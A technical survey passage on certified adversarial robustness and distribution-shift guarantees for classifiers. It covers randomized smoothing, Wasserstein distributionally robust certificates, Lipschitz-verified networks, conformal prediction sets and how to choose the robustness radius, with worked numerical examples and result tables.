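$$\text{loss under an attack}\ \le\ \text{worst-case loss}\ \le\ \text{certificate}.$$

A model that withstands one attack may still fail against another. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out that stronger attacks later broke many defenses that had looked robust.

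Exact methods determine whether any permitted change to an input alters the answer, but in 2019 none worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Conservative methods scale better, but they either prove that no such change exists or give no answer, sometimes even when the input is safe. One such method computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network, layer by layer. It ignores how the units are related. If two units both equal $x$, and $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a refined version, CROWN-IBP, and counts an image as certified only if the true class provably scores higher than every other class under all permitted changes.

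### A certificate from the price of movement

Sinha and colleagues obtain their certificate from the dual, in which a price $g$ on movement replaces the search over distributions. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of the training set,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le r}R_Q(f)\ \le\ gr+\frac1n\sum_i\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-g\,c(z,z_i)\big]+\epsilon_n(t).$$

Here $W_c$ is the lowest average transport cost. With squared distance as the cost, a radius of 0.04 corresponds to an order-2 Wasserstein distance of 0.2. The sum is the average robust loss, and $\epsilon_n(t)$ allows for sampling error. Sinha and colleagues prove the inequality simultaneously for all radii, penalties and settings of the model's weights, so the designer can choose them after seeing the data.

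For a fixed $g$, the bound without its sampling term is a straight line in $r$ with slope $g$. The worst-case loss around the training data is a concave curve in $r$. The line touches this curve at the radius that training achieved and may lie above it elsewhere. In the earlier example, the classifier's four training examples lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from an error, and the transport cost is the distance. With $g=2.5$, the line is $0.3125+2.5r$.

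| Radius | Worst-case error rate | Certificate at price 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 56% |
| 0.175 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.275 | 87.5% | 100% |

At radius 0.275 this certificate is vacuous, although the true worst case is not. A penalty of 1.25 would give a bound of exactly 87.5% there. The certificate is valid at every radius, but a designer who cares about a radius far from the achieved one should recompute it with a different penalty.

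The weakest part of the guarantee is the sampling term, which grows like $\sqrt{d/n}$ for a model with $d$ weights and $n$ training examples. This makes the guarantee of no use for a network with more weights than examples. Sinha and colleagues concede that the term may be too large for security-critical use. They suggest applying the dual to test examples, which bounds the loss on every distribution near the test sample. If the model and the dual's penalty parameter are fixed beforehand and the loss lies between 0 and 1, extending this bound to distributions near $P$ requires an allowance of less than 0.02 with 10,000 test examples, at a failure probability of 0.001. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value.

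Sinha and colleagues plotted the certificate against the worst-case loss on test data, for the points in the plane and for MNIST. The certificate stayed above the test loss in both cases, and for the points in the plane the two curves almost touched near the achieved radius. The plots leave out the sampling term, so they support the shape of the bound but not the full guarantee. On the 2% of MNIST training images where the net loss was not concave, gradient ascent may have stopped too low, which would make the computed certificate too low as well.

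They also attacked five MNIST networks, one trained with ERM and four with robust methods. All five classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly. Under projected gradient attacks, all four robust networks made fewer errors than the ERM network, and the one trained with the fixed penalty did best. This held even for attacks under the maximum norm, although training had used Euclidean distance. Attacks give only lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so these results don't certify robustness.

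### Noise around a single input

Randomized smoothing makes no assumption about the network. Someone who wants to classify an image $x$ adds Gaussian noise to it many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier. Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for it, and Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, $p_A$ the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within Euclidean distance

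$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With two classes this reduces to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, the certified distance is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around $x$, and we know only that the network labels 90% of this cloud "cat". An adversary tries to move the cloud so that less than half of it is labeled "cat". In the worst case, the other 10% lies behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That boundary is 1.28 noise levels from $x$, so the center of the cloud reaches it after a move of 0.64, when exactly half of the cloud has crossed. After a move of length $s$, the share still labeled "cat" is at least $\Phi(1.28-s/\sigma)$, which is 61% for a move of 0.5.

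Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula is tight. For any move longer than $R$, there is a network with the same probabilities at $x$ whose smoothed answer changes. The network being certified may not be that one, so its smoothed answer can stay the same well beyond $R$.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses an estimate. In its CIFAR-10 tests, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 100 noisy copies to pick the candidate class and 10,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, with an error probability of 0.001. If the lower bound is under one half, the classifier abstains. When 9,000 of the 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.89, and the certified distance at noise 0.5 drops from 0.64 to about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 agree, the lower bound is 0.9993, so no image can have a certified distance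 above 3.2 times the noise level.

The usual summary is certified accuracy at radius $r$, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Cohen and colleagues reported this measure for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Radius | Noise level | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
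| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 color levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in a thousand pixels. But brightening a whole 224 by 224 pixel color image by two levels moves it by slightly more than 3.

Later methods raised the certified accuracy, often by removing the noise before classification. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, cleans each noisy copy in one step. Errors in the model's estimate of the noise cause a distribution shift, because the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. The researchers searched for noise that makes this shift worst and trained the classifier on the resulting images. This gave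 the best certified accuracies up to then on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

No single newer method is best overall. GENELLIPS, the method of *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), certified more CIFAR-10 images than the earlier methods it was compared with at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet, diffusion-based methods remained ahead but took 9 to 12 times as long to run. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5, the highest in its own comparison.

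A certificate for single inputs covers any shift that moves each input by no more than the certified radius, and therefore a ball of order infinity. It also gives a weaker guarantee for order 1, where only the average move is bounded. If the average move is at most 0.1, at most a fifth of the images can move by 0.5 or more. A classifier with a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 then has an accuracy of at least 29% under any such shift, provided the images keep their labels.

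Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, study both kinds of bound in control engineering. They use recorded trajectories of a system with unknown dynamics to estimate the region that future trajectories will stay in. They bound the probability that a new trajectory leaves this region when an adversary may move it by a fixed distance, and then extend the guarantee to shifts of the whole distribution, measured in order-1 Wasserstein distance.

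### Noise around a whole distribution

Kumar and colleagues certify the accuracy on a distribution directly. Their model adds noise to each input once and classifies the result, without a vote. If its accuracy on $P$ is $a$, then on every $Q$ within order-1 distance $r$ its accuracy is at least

$$a-\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{r}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big).$$

The second term, written with the error function erf, is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within $r/(2\sigma)$ of zero.

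The proof uses a transport plan that turns $P$ into $Q$ at an average distance of at most $r$. The plan pairs each input $x$ with an input $x'$ that has the same label, because the distance between inputs with different labels is infinite. At each input, the probability of a correct answer is the share of the surrounding noise cloud that the network classifies correctly. The shares at $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most the total variation distance between their clouds. For Gaussian clouds whose centers are $s$ apart, that distance is $\operatorname{erf}(s/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma))$.

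The error function is concave in $s$, rising steeply at first and then flattening. By Jensen's inequality, its average over all the pairs is at most its value at the average distance, and that distance is at most $r$.

Averaging a classifier's 0-or-1 error over Gaussian noise also gives the error a finite Lipschitz constant, which it otherwise lacks. The averaged error changes by at most $0.4/\sigma$ per unit of distance, for any network.

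For a model with 90% accuracy on $P$, the certificate declines as follows.

| Radius | Largest possible drop (percentage points) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 20 | 70% |
| $\sigma$ | 38 | 52% |
| $2\sigma$ | 68 | 22% |
| $3\sigma$ | 87 | 3% |
| $3.3\sigma$ | 90 | 0% |

Near $3.3\sigma$ the certificate becomes vacuous because it guarantees only an accuracy of at least 0%, which every model has. The model's actual accuracy under a shift of that size could still be 90%.

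The guaranteed accuracy also falls faster than it has to, because the certificate uses only the average accuracy. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on each input, and each input moves by exactly $\sigma$. The flat-boundary argument then guarantees 61% accuracy, compared with 52% from the certificate. A majority vote over many noisy copies would be right on every input for moves up to $1.28\sigma$, but would have no guarantee beyond that.

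In return, certifying a whole distribution takes little compute. Kumar and colleagues computed a certificate with 99.9% confidence from 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds. The smoothing test above used 10,000 noisy copies for a single image.

A test of the certificate for pixel noise on CIFAR-10 used an attack that applied its perturbation budget only to images that a small change could push into the wrong class. Under this attack, the accuracy of an undefended network fell far below the certified accuracy of the network with noise.

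The bound also works in the other direction, from $Q$ back to $P$. Kumar and colleagues apply it to "unlearnable" data, images that someone has altered slightly so that a model trained on them performs well on altered images and badly on clean ones. Their method uses accuracy on altered validation images to certify a minimum accuracy on clean images. In the experiment, the two accuracies were similar, though noise had lowered both substantially.

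### Noise in color instead of pixels

The proof also works when Kumar and colleagues randomize the setting of an image transformation instead of adding Gaussian noise to pixels, and measure the shift in the units of that setting. A setting of zero must leave the image unchanged, and applying two transformations in a row must equal applying one whose setting is the sum of their settings.

For color shifts, a setting of (1, −1, 0) doubles the red values, halves the green ones and leaves blue unchanged. The image is then rescaled so that its highest value is 1. The size of this shift is the Euclidean length of the setting, $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. If the noise in the setting is 0.8, shifting every image by this much can lower accuracy by at most 62 percentage points. With noise of 10, the limit is 6 points. Such strong noise usually leaves one color channel much brighter than the others, so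 the model must recognize objects from roughly one channel.

In the extreme case, the certified accuracy does not decline as the radius grows. Kumar and colleagues kept one of the three color channels at random and discarded the others. Rescaling the remaining channel removes any factor that a color shift applied to it, so the model receives the same input before and after the shift. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.1% at every radius. The same idea works for hue because hues form a circle. After a random rotation of up to 180 degrees in either direction, an image and its hue-shifted copy have the same distribution.

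For brightness and saturation, the noise is uniform between 0 and a maximum $a$, and the distance is the sum of the two settings. The certified accuracy falls linearly, by $r/a$. With the maximum of 12 used in one comparison, each unit of shift lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points. A brightness setting of 1 adds the image's mean brightness to every pixel before rescaling. The proof covers only settings of zero or more, so it excludes reductions.

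Kumar and colleagues compared these certificates with the measured accuracy of ordinary networks. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of a network trained without noise, and for hue it almost matched the measured accuracy of a network trained with noise. The comparison favors the ordinary networks because they were measured on random shifts, while the certificate also covers the worst ones.

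These guarantees are strong because they cover only a few kinds of shift. For example, the 87.1% figure does not apply at any radius if the color shift comes with even a little pixel noise.

### Networks with a verified Lipschitz constant

Another way to get a guarantee is to bound the Lipschitz constant of the network itself. Ordinary deep networks have extremely large Lipschitz constants, but some are designed to have small ones. If the lead of the top class over every other class changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a lead of $m$ cannot vanish within a distance of $m/L$, and proving this requires no random sampling.

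*LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters. Its networks had higher certified accuracy than earlier ones in every comparison except CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), where an older network had the highest, at 49.0%. Scaling the networks up further with extra training data raised their accuracy on unaltered images but lowered their certified accuracy.

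Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, combine such a constant with a radius for covariate shift. They assume that the order-1 distance between the two input distributions is at most $r$, that the loss changes by at most $L_\ell$ per unit of the prediction, and that a verifier has shown the prediction to change by at most $L_f$ per unit of input. They conclude that

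$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+r\,L_\ell L_f.$$

The conclusion can be false under these assumptions. Suppose every input at 0 has the label "no" and every input at 1 has the label "yes". The share of inputs at 0 falls from 90% in training to 10% in deployment, which is a covariate shift of size 0.8. A model that always predicts "no" has $L_f=0$, so the formula gives an upper bound of 10% on its error rate in deployment, but the actual rate is 90%.

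The error is in the step that compares the expected loss at two inputs. The proof uses the same distribution of labels for both, but under covariate shift each input keeps its own. The bound can be repaired with one more assumption. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the label probabilities change by at most $K$ per unit of input in total variation, then

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+r\,(L_\ell L_f+K).$$

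In the example, $K$ is 1, and the repaired bound gives 10% + 80% = 90%, which is the true error rate. $K$ is a property of the data, so no verifier can compute it from the network. The original formula holds if examples keep their labels when they move, as in the certificates of Sinha and Kumar. It is then the ordinary Lipschitz bound with a verified constant.

### Prediction sets with a raised threshold

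A classifier can also return a set of labels instead of one. Conformal prediction builds these sets to contain the true label with a chosen probability, say 90%. The designer scores each example in a labeled calibration set, for instance as 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the true label, and then picks a threshold so that 90% of these scores are at or below it. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

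*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding $\eta$ to this threshold preserves the guarantee if the distribution of scores moves by at most $\eta$ in the order-infinity distance. This works because some transport plan moves every score by at most $\eta$, so a score that was below the old threshold stays below the raised one.

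The method also allows a small fraction of the scores to move arbitrarily far. If that fraction is 2%, the designer uses the 92nd percentile of the calibration scores instead of the 90th and adds $\eta$. This covers cases where a few scores change so much that the order-infinity distance would be very large.

Sampling error needs its own correction, because ordinary conformal prediction reaches 90% coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. In an ImageNet test without any shift, Long and colleagues drew 1,000 calibration images at a time, and only 54.7% of the draws gave at least 90% coverage. With a 93.4% threshold, every draw reached 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 1.8 labels to 2.7.

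A prediction set is also vacuous if it includes every label, since it then always contains the right one. A threshold of 0.97 admits every label with a probability of at least 3%. Adding 0.03 raises the threshold to 1, the maximum score, so it admits all 1,000 labels. When Long and colleagues added a radius of 0.03 in the test without shift, the set included every label in 6% of the draws.

To test their method under shift, they calibrated on clean images and evaluated on images with added noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. They set $\eta$ to 0.002 and the free fraction to 2% so that an earlier method would reach 90% coverage at the mildest level. Under mild motion blur, their adjusted sets met the target in every draw, with a median size of 6.8 labels. A version that handled sampling error with a Wasserstein radius returned all 1,000 labels in 34% of the draws. Without adjustment,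 coverage under Gaussian noise was 87% at the mildest level and 50% at the most severe. The guarantee for the adjusted sets held at the two mildest levels for all three corruptions, and less reliably at higher levels.

The experiment took the values of $\eta$ and the free fraction from the corrupted images themselves, so it shows that the correction can work at a suitable size, but a designer would still have to find that size before deployment. To convert a radius in pixels into a radius in scores, the designer would again need a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how steeply the model's probabilities change with the image.

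### Which assumptions can be checked

The assumptions about the model can mostly be checked before deployment, while those about the shift cannot.

| Certificate | Checkable beforehand | Depends on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Bounded loss; net loss concave at the chosen price | Average transport cost at most $r$; labels move with inputs |
| Cohen and colleagues | Top-class probability under noise, up to sampling error | Each input moves at most $R$; its label stays right |
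| Kumar and colleagues | Accuracy under noise; settings of the transformation add up | Shift consists of the chosen transformation, at most $r$ on average; labels move with inputs |
| Gokavarapu and colleagues, repaired | Lipschitz constants of loss and network | Covariate shift only, at most $r$; label probabilities change slowly with the input |
| Long and colleagues | Independent calibration examples | Scores move at most $\eta$, apart from a known fraction |

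Unlabeled inputs from deployment help with part of the last column, since they can be used to estimate how far the inputs have moved, but not whether the labels still follow the old rule. The scores in conformal prediction also depend on the true label, so estimating $\eta$ directly requires labeled deployment data. A designer with enough of that data can measure the model's accuracy on it and needs a certificate much less.

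## How is the radius chosen, and what does a larger one cost?

A ball around the training examples has to cover two separate distances. The examples are a random sample, so their empirical distribution $\hat P$ differs from the training distribution $P$, and the deployment distribution $Q$ may differ from $P$ as well. By the triangle inequality,

$$W(\hat P,Q)\le W(\hat P,P)+W(P,Q).$$

If sampling error accounts for at most 0.1 and the shift for at most 0.3, a radius of 0.4 is enough. More training data reduces the sampling error but not the shift. Most of the theory on choosing a radius deals only with sampling error and therefore recommends a radius that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. A designer who follows it with a very large data set ends up with almost no protection against a real shift.

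### How fast sampling error shrinks

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn set the radius with a theorem by Fournier and Guillin on the distance between a sample and its source. Guo restates the result. Suppose each example consists of $k$ numbers, with $k$ above 2, and extreme values are rare enough. For large $n$, the ball contains $P$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

$$r=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/k}.$$

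The radius therefore shrinks like $n^{-1/k}$. This rate comes from the spacing between examples. If a $k$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is divided into $n$ equal cells, each cell has sides of length $n^{-1/k}$. Even with one example at the center of every cell, a typical point is a distance of that order from the nearest example, so mass has to travel about that far.

Halving the radius takes $2^k$ times as much data, which is 8 times in three dimensions and 1,024 times in ten. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, a thousandfold increase in data shrinks the radius by about 0.2%. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, call the radius "almost constant" in high dimensions. The designer also needs values for $c_1$ and $c_2$, which depend on how often $P$ produces extreme values.

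### Covering the loss instead of the distribution

The radius only needs to be large enough that the worst-case loss over the ball is at least the expected loss under $P$, which can be true even when $P$ lies far outside the ball.

Suppose a single convex loss has Lipschitz constant 1 and standard deviation 1, and the sample is 10,000 examples of unrestricted ten-dimensional data. The average loss on the sample typically differs from the expected loss by about 0.01, whatever the dimension. An order-1 ball of radius 0.02 adds 0.02 to the average loss, or two standard errors, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the expected loss with about 98% confidence. The distance from $\hat P$ to $P$ is much larger than this radius, on the order of $10{,}000^{-1/10}$, or 0.4.

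Training chooses a model after seeing the data, so a useful bound has to hold for every candidate model at once. Researchers first proved such bounds for linear models, with a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Gao then treated much broader classes, but with error terms that vanish only if the radius goes to zero. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed those terms. Their theorem applies to order-2 balls whose radius lies between a lower limit proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ and an upper limit that hardly depends on $n$. With high probability, the worst-case loss around the sample is then at least the expected loss under every $Q$ with

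$$W_2(P,Q)^2\le r\,(r-r_n),$$

where $r_n$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The radius can stay fixed as the data grow, and whatever sampling error does not use up covers a real shift. With $r=0.5$ and $r_n=0.1$, the guarantee covers every shift up to $\sqrt{0.5\times0.4}$, or about 0.45.

The theorem requires smooth losses on a bounded region of data. It also requires every loss in the class to vary with the input. If a loss is flat around the data, enlarging the ball slightly has little effect on it, so the enlargement can't compensate for sampling error.

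Le and Malick drop the smoothness condition, which extends the result to ReLU networks, and allow many other transport costs. Their radius is a cap on the average transport cost. If the cost is distance, the cap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If the cost is squared distance, a cap of that size corresponds to a distance that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, which is slower but still independent of the dimension of the data. However, for a model with many weights, the constant in front of $1/\sqrt n$ grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of weights, so a network with more weights than training examples may need a radius too large to be useful.

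The theorem by Azizian and colleagues requires a radius below half of what they call the critical radius. If the ball is large enough for every example to reach the point where the loss is highest, the worst-case loss is the highest possible loss, regardless of the data. For the earlier classifier with examples at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from an error, this happens at an order-1 radius of 0.375, the average of the four distances, and the worst-case error rate is then 100%. The critical radius of a class of models is the smallest such threshold in the class. Le and Malick set no upper limit for their guarantee, but they point out that it becomes vacuous if the radius is too far above the critical one.

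### Why training data cannot show how large the shift will be

Suppose two hospitals buy software trained on the same set of scans. One has the same machines and patients as the hospital that supplied the scans, and the other has a different scanner. Any rule that computes a radius from the training data alone gives both hospitals the same radius. That radius may be too large for the first hospital and too small for the second.

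Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call it "hopeless" to learn from training data alone when the shift is arbitrary and unknown. They therefore assume the designer knows something about $Q$. In one of their examples, a study of heart disease includes too many elderly men, but the researchers know the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. In another, a manufacturer expects a recession to reduce average demand by at least a given percentage.

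The method looks for the distribution that agrees with this knowledge and has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution. For example, if half of the recorded patients are 30 and half are 70, their average age is 50. The closest reweighting with an average between 40 and 45 puts 62.5% of the weight on the younger group and 37.5% on the older one, which gives an average of 45.

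Sutter and colleagues then put a ball around the reweighted data, measuring distance by relative entropy (also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Knowledge about the shift moves the center of the ball, so the radius $r$ only has to cover sampling error. With $n$ samples, the probability that the true loss exceeds the computed bound falls roughly like $e^{-rn}$. However, the bound applies only to the distribution that the reweighting rule selects. If the disease is also more common among 30-year-olds in the general population than in the study, correcting for age does not correct for that difference.

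### Where a designer can get a radius

Cross-validation is a common way to set a parameter like the radius. The designer holds out part of the data, trains on the rest with several radii, and keeps the radius with the lowest loss on the held-out part. If the splits are random, the held-out examples also come from $P$, so this can only tune the radius for sampling error and will tend to favor a small one even if a large shift is coming. Sometimes cross-validation can't distinguish the candidates. In Guo's newsvendor experiments, where an order-1 ball never changes the order quantity, seven candidate radii tied in all 100 validation comparisons.

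The radius can also be set with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the original sample. In the same newsvendor experiments, Guo aimed for balls that contain the true distribution 95% of the time, and those with a bootstrap radius did so 91% of the time.

Past environments are more informative about real shifts. A designer with data from many hospitals or years can measure how far each new one was from the data available before it, and choose a radius that would have covered most of these distances. If the next shift is like a random draw from the same collection, it exceeds the largest of $T$ past shifts with probability at most $1/(T+1)$, so 95% confidence requires at least 19 past shifts. The distances are hard to measure in high dimensions, because two samples from the same distribution can look far apart for the reason given above.

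Experts can help choose the radius if it has a unit they understand. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) provides such a unit for studies that add outside data to their own. For a continuous outcome that can take any value, the largest change in the average outcome over an order-1 Wasserstein ball equals the radius. If the outcome is blood pressure, a doctor can choose the radius by judging how far off the average in the outside data might be. Few people could make a similar judgment about the Euclidean distance between photographs.

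For images, researchers mostly choose the radius by convention. Standard comparisons use a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. A shared radius lets researchers rank methods, but nobody derived it from the shifts a model will face with a particular camera or in a particular hospital.

### Learning the center and the radius

Guo proposes learning the radius from many related tasks. For each task, one model predicts the data distribution, and this prediction becomes the center of the ball. A second model predicts how far the center is from the true distribution, using features such as the sample size and the volatility of the data. Guo then uses separate calibration tasks to correct the predicted radius. The error on each calibration task is the true distance minus the predicted distance. With 99 calibration tasks and a target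 of 95%, Guo adds the 95th smallest error to every new predicted radius. If the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, meaning that their order carries no information, the corrected ball contains the true distribution with at least 95% probability.

The largest test had 25,000 simulated newsvendor tasks with five types of demand. The corrected balls had an average radius of 10.0 and contained the true distribution in 95.5% of tasks, though this ranged from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand type and sample size. Balls with a fixed radius of 26.6 contained it in 99.1% of tasks. Guo found no benefit from the correction here, since the uncorrected balls already contained it in 95.6%.

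Orders based on the learned centers cost an average of 1.22 more than the best possible orders, while orders based on past demand alone cost 0.68 more. The radius could not have caused this difference, because it doesn't affect the order.

In 4,000 simulated portfolio tasks, the correction raised coverage from 81% to 95% but did not detectably improve the investment decisions. These coverage figures rely on an approximate distance, which was off by 25% on average in the ten cases where Guo had both a converged approximation and the exact value.

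Guo also tested the method under shift. A neural network that took current conditions into account produced the learned center, which Guo compared with a ball around past data, with the same kind of correction to the ball's radius. As before, the target was 95% and the distances were approximate.

| Test condition | Coverage, learned center | Coverage, past data as center |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions within the range seen before | 94.7% | 95.3% |
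| Lower than any seen before | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Higher than any seen before | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| Predictive model of the wrong form | 19.4% | 68.9% |

The guarantee doesn't apply in the last three rows, because the test tasks are no longer exchangeable with the calibration tasks. A radius learned from past shifts is a prediction about future shifts, and it can be wrong when conditions change in a new way.

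Feedback after a shift helps in choosing the radius. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 time points, a radius fixed in advance covered 59% of the points and never recovered from an abrupt change. A radius that grew after failures and shrank after successes covered 95% and recovered within 123 observations. But the radius adapts only after the shift arrives, so the first decisions after the change remain unprotected.

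Learning the radius also requires a true distance for every calibration task. A designer can get one from simulations, where the distribution is known, or estimate it from repeated environments or an observable substitute. An ordinary application with a single data set has none of these. In tests on real stock returns, Guo had only 12 calibration periods. A 95% guarantee would have required a 13th error, so the corrected radius was infinite.

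### Paying for protection

If the radius is too small, the ball may not contain the true distribution. If it is too large, the bound on the loss can be extremely loose (Wang, Wang and Honorio, 2023, *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*). A larger radius can also make the model worse, because training has to allow for distributions that will never occur.

Suppose all the data lie exactly on the line $y=3x$ and the average size of $x$ is 1. We train a line through the origin with slope $w$, absolute loss and an order-1 ball in which only the inputs can move. For slopes between 0 and 3, the worst-case loss is

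$$(3-w)+r\,w.$$

The best slope is 3 at any radius below 1, and the line fits the data perfectly. Once the radius exceeds 1, the best slope drops to 0, so the prediction no longer depends on the input and the average error is 3 even without a shift. At a radius of 1.1, the flat line still solves the robust problem correctly, because its worst-case loss is 3, compared with 3.3 for the correct line. But it is better only in the part of the ball where the inputs have moved so far that they carry almost no information about the label.

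A larger radius can also make neural networks harder to train, because the search for the worst input covers a wider region, with more local peaks where it can stop. A common form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alters each image in ten steps, each changing a pixel by up to 2/255, and a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Ten such steps can change a pixel by at most 20/255, so a much larger radius would require more or larger steps.

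### When robustness and accuracy conflict

A pointwise bound can be so large that no classifier succeeds. Suppose a measurement has an average of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5. The best classifier uses the sign of the measurement and is wrong 2.3% of the time. If an adversary can move every measurement by 0.5, the lowest possible error rate is 15.9%. If the adversary can move every measurement by 1, it can give both classes the same distribution centered on zero, and no classifier does better than chance.

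Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, analyzes the same situation with many features. The class averages are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, both classes have the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most $r$. The best classifier adds up the features with weights $w$ and looks at the sign of the sum. For any $r$ smaller than the length of $\mu$, its weights are

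$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where}\qquad \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|=r.$$

The threat of an attack therefore has the same effect on the weights as adding noise of variance $\tau$ to every feature. This matters most for features with little noise of their own.

For example, suppose the first feature averages 1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.2 or −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ordinary classifier gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first because it varies so little. For $r=0.5$, $\tau$ is about 0.85, and the robust classifier gives the first feature more than twice the weight of the second.

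| Classifier | Error rate without attack | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for unaltered data | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Best for radius 0.5 | 13.9% | 29.4% |

Both classifiers use the exact distributions, so more data would not improve either row. The conflict comes from the second feature, which is informative but easy to reverse with a small change. If all the features were independent and had the same noise, the two classifiers would be identical, and robustness would not reduce accuracy on unaltered data.

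*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews similar earlier explanations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness conflict for certain data distributions, and Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict in image classifiers to features that are predictive but easily altered.

### How much accuracy it costs in practice

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at each of five radii. The last column shows accuracy under a projected gradient attack of the same radius as in training.

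| Training radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 65.5% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% |

Training for the largest radius lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 11 percentage points. The loss was 20 points on CIFAR-100 and 9 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Training for too large a radius also reduces accuracy under small attacks. Under an attack of size 1/255, the network trained for 8/255 classified 80.3% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 86.8% for the network trained for 1/255.

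Whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Under an attack of 8/255, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified every image. If a fraction $q$ of the images are attacked this way and the rest are unaltered, the robust network gains $43.1q$ points of overall accuracy from the attacked images and loses $11(1-q)$ from the rest, so it is more accurate overall only if more than about 20% of the images are attacked. The threshold would be much lower in an application where a single successful attack does great harm.

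In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the accuracy of 186 robust models published from 2018 to 2024 with that of ordinary models on unaltered images. Papers on robust models usually report this accuracy without saying what ordinary training would have achieved, so Bunzel looked up the ordinary models. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the robust models were, on average.

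| Data set and radius | Compared with a similar architecture | Compared with the same architecture | Compared with the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
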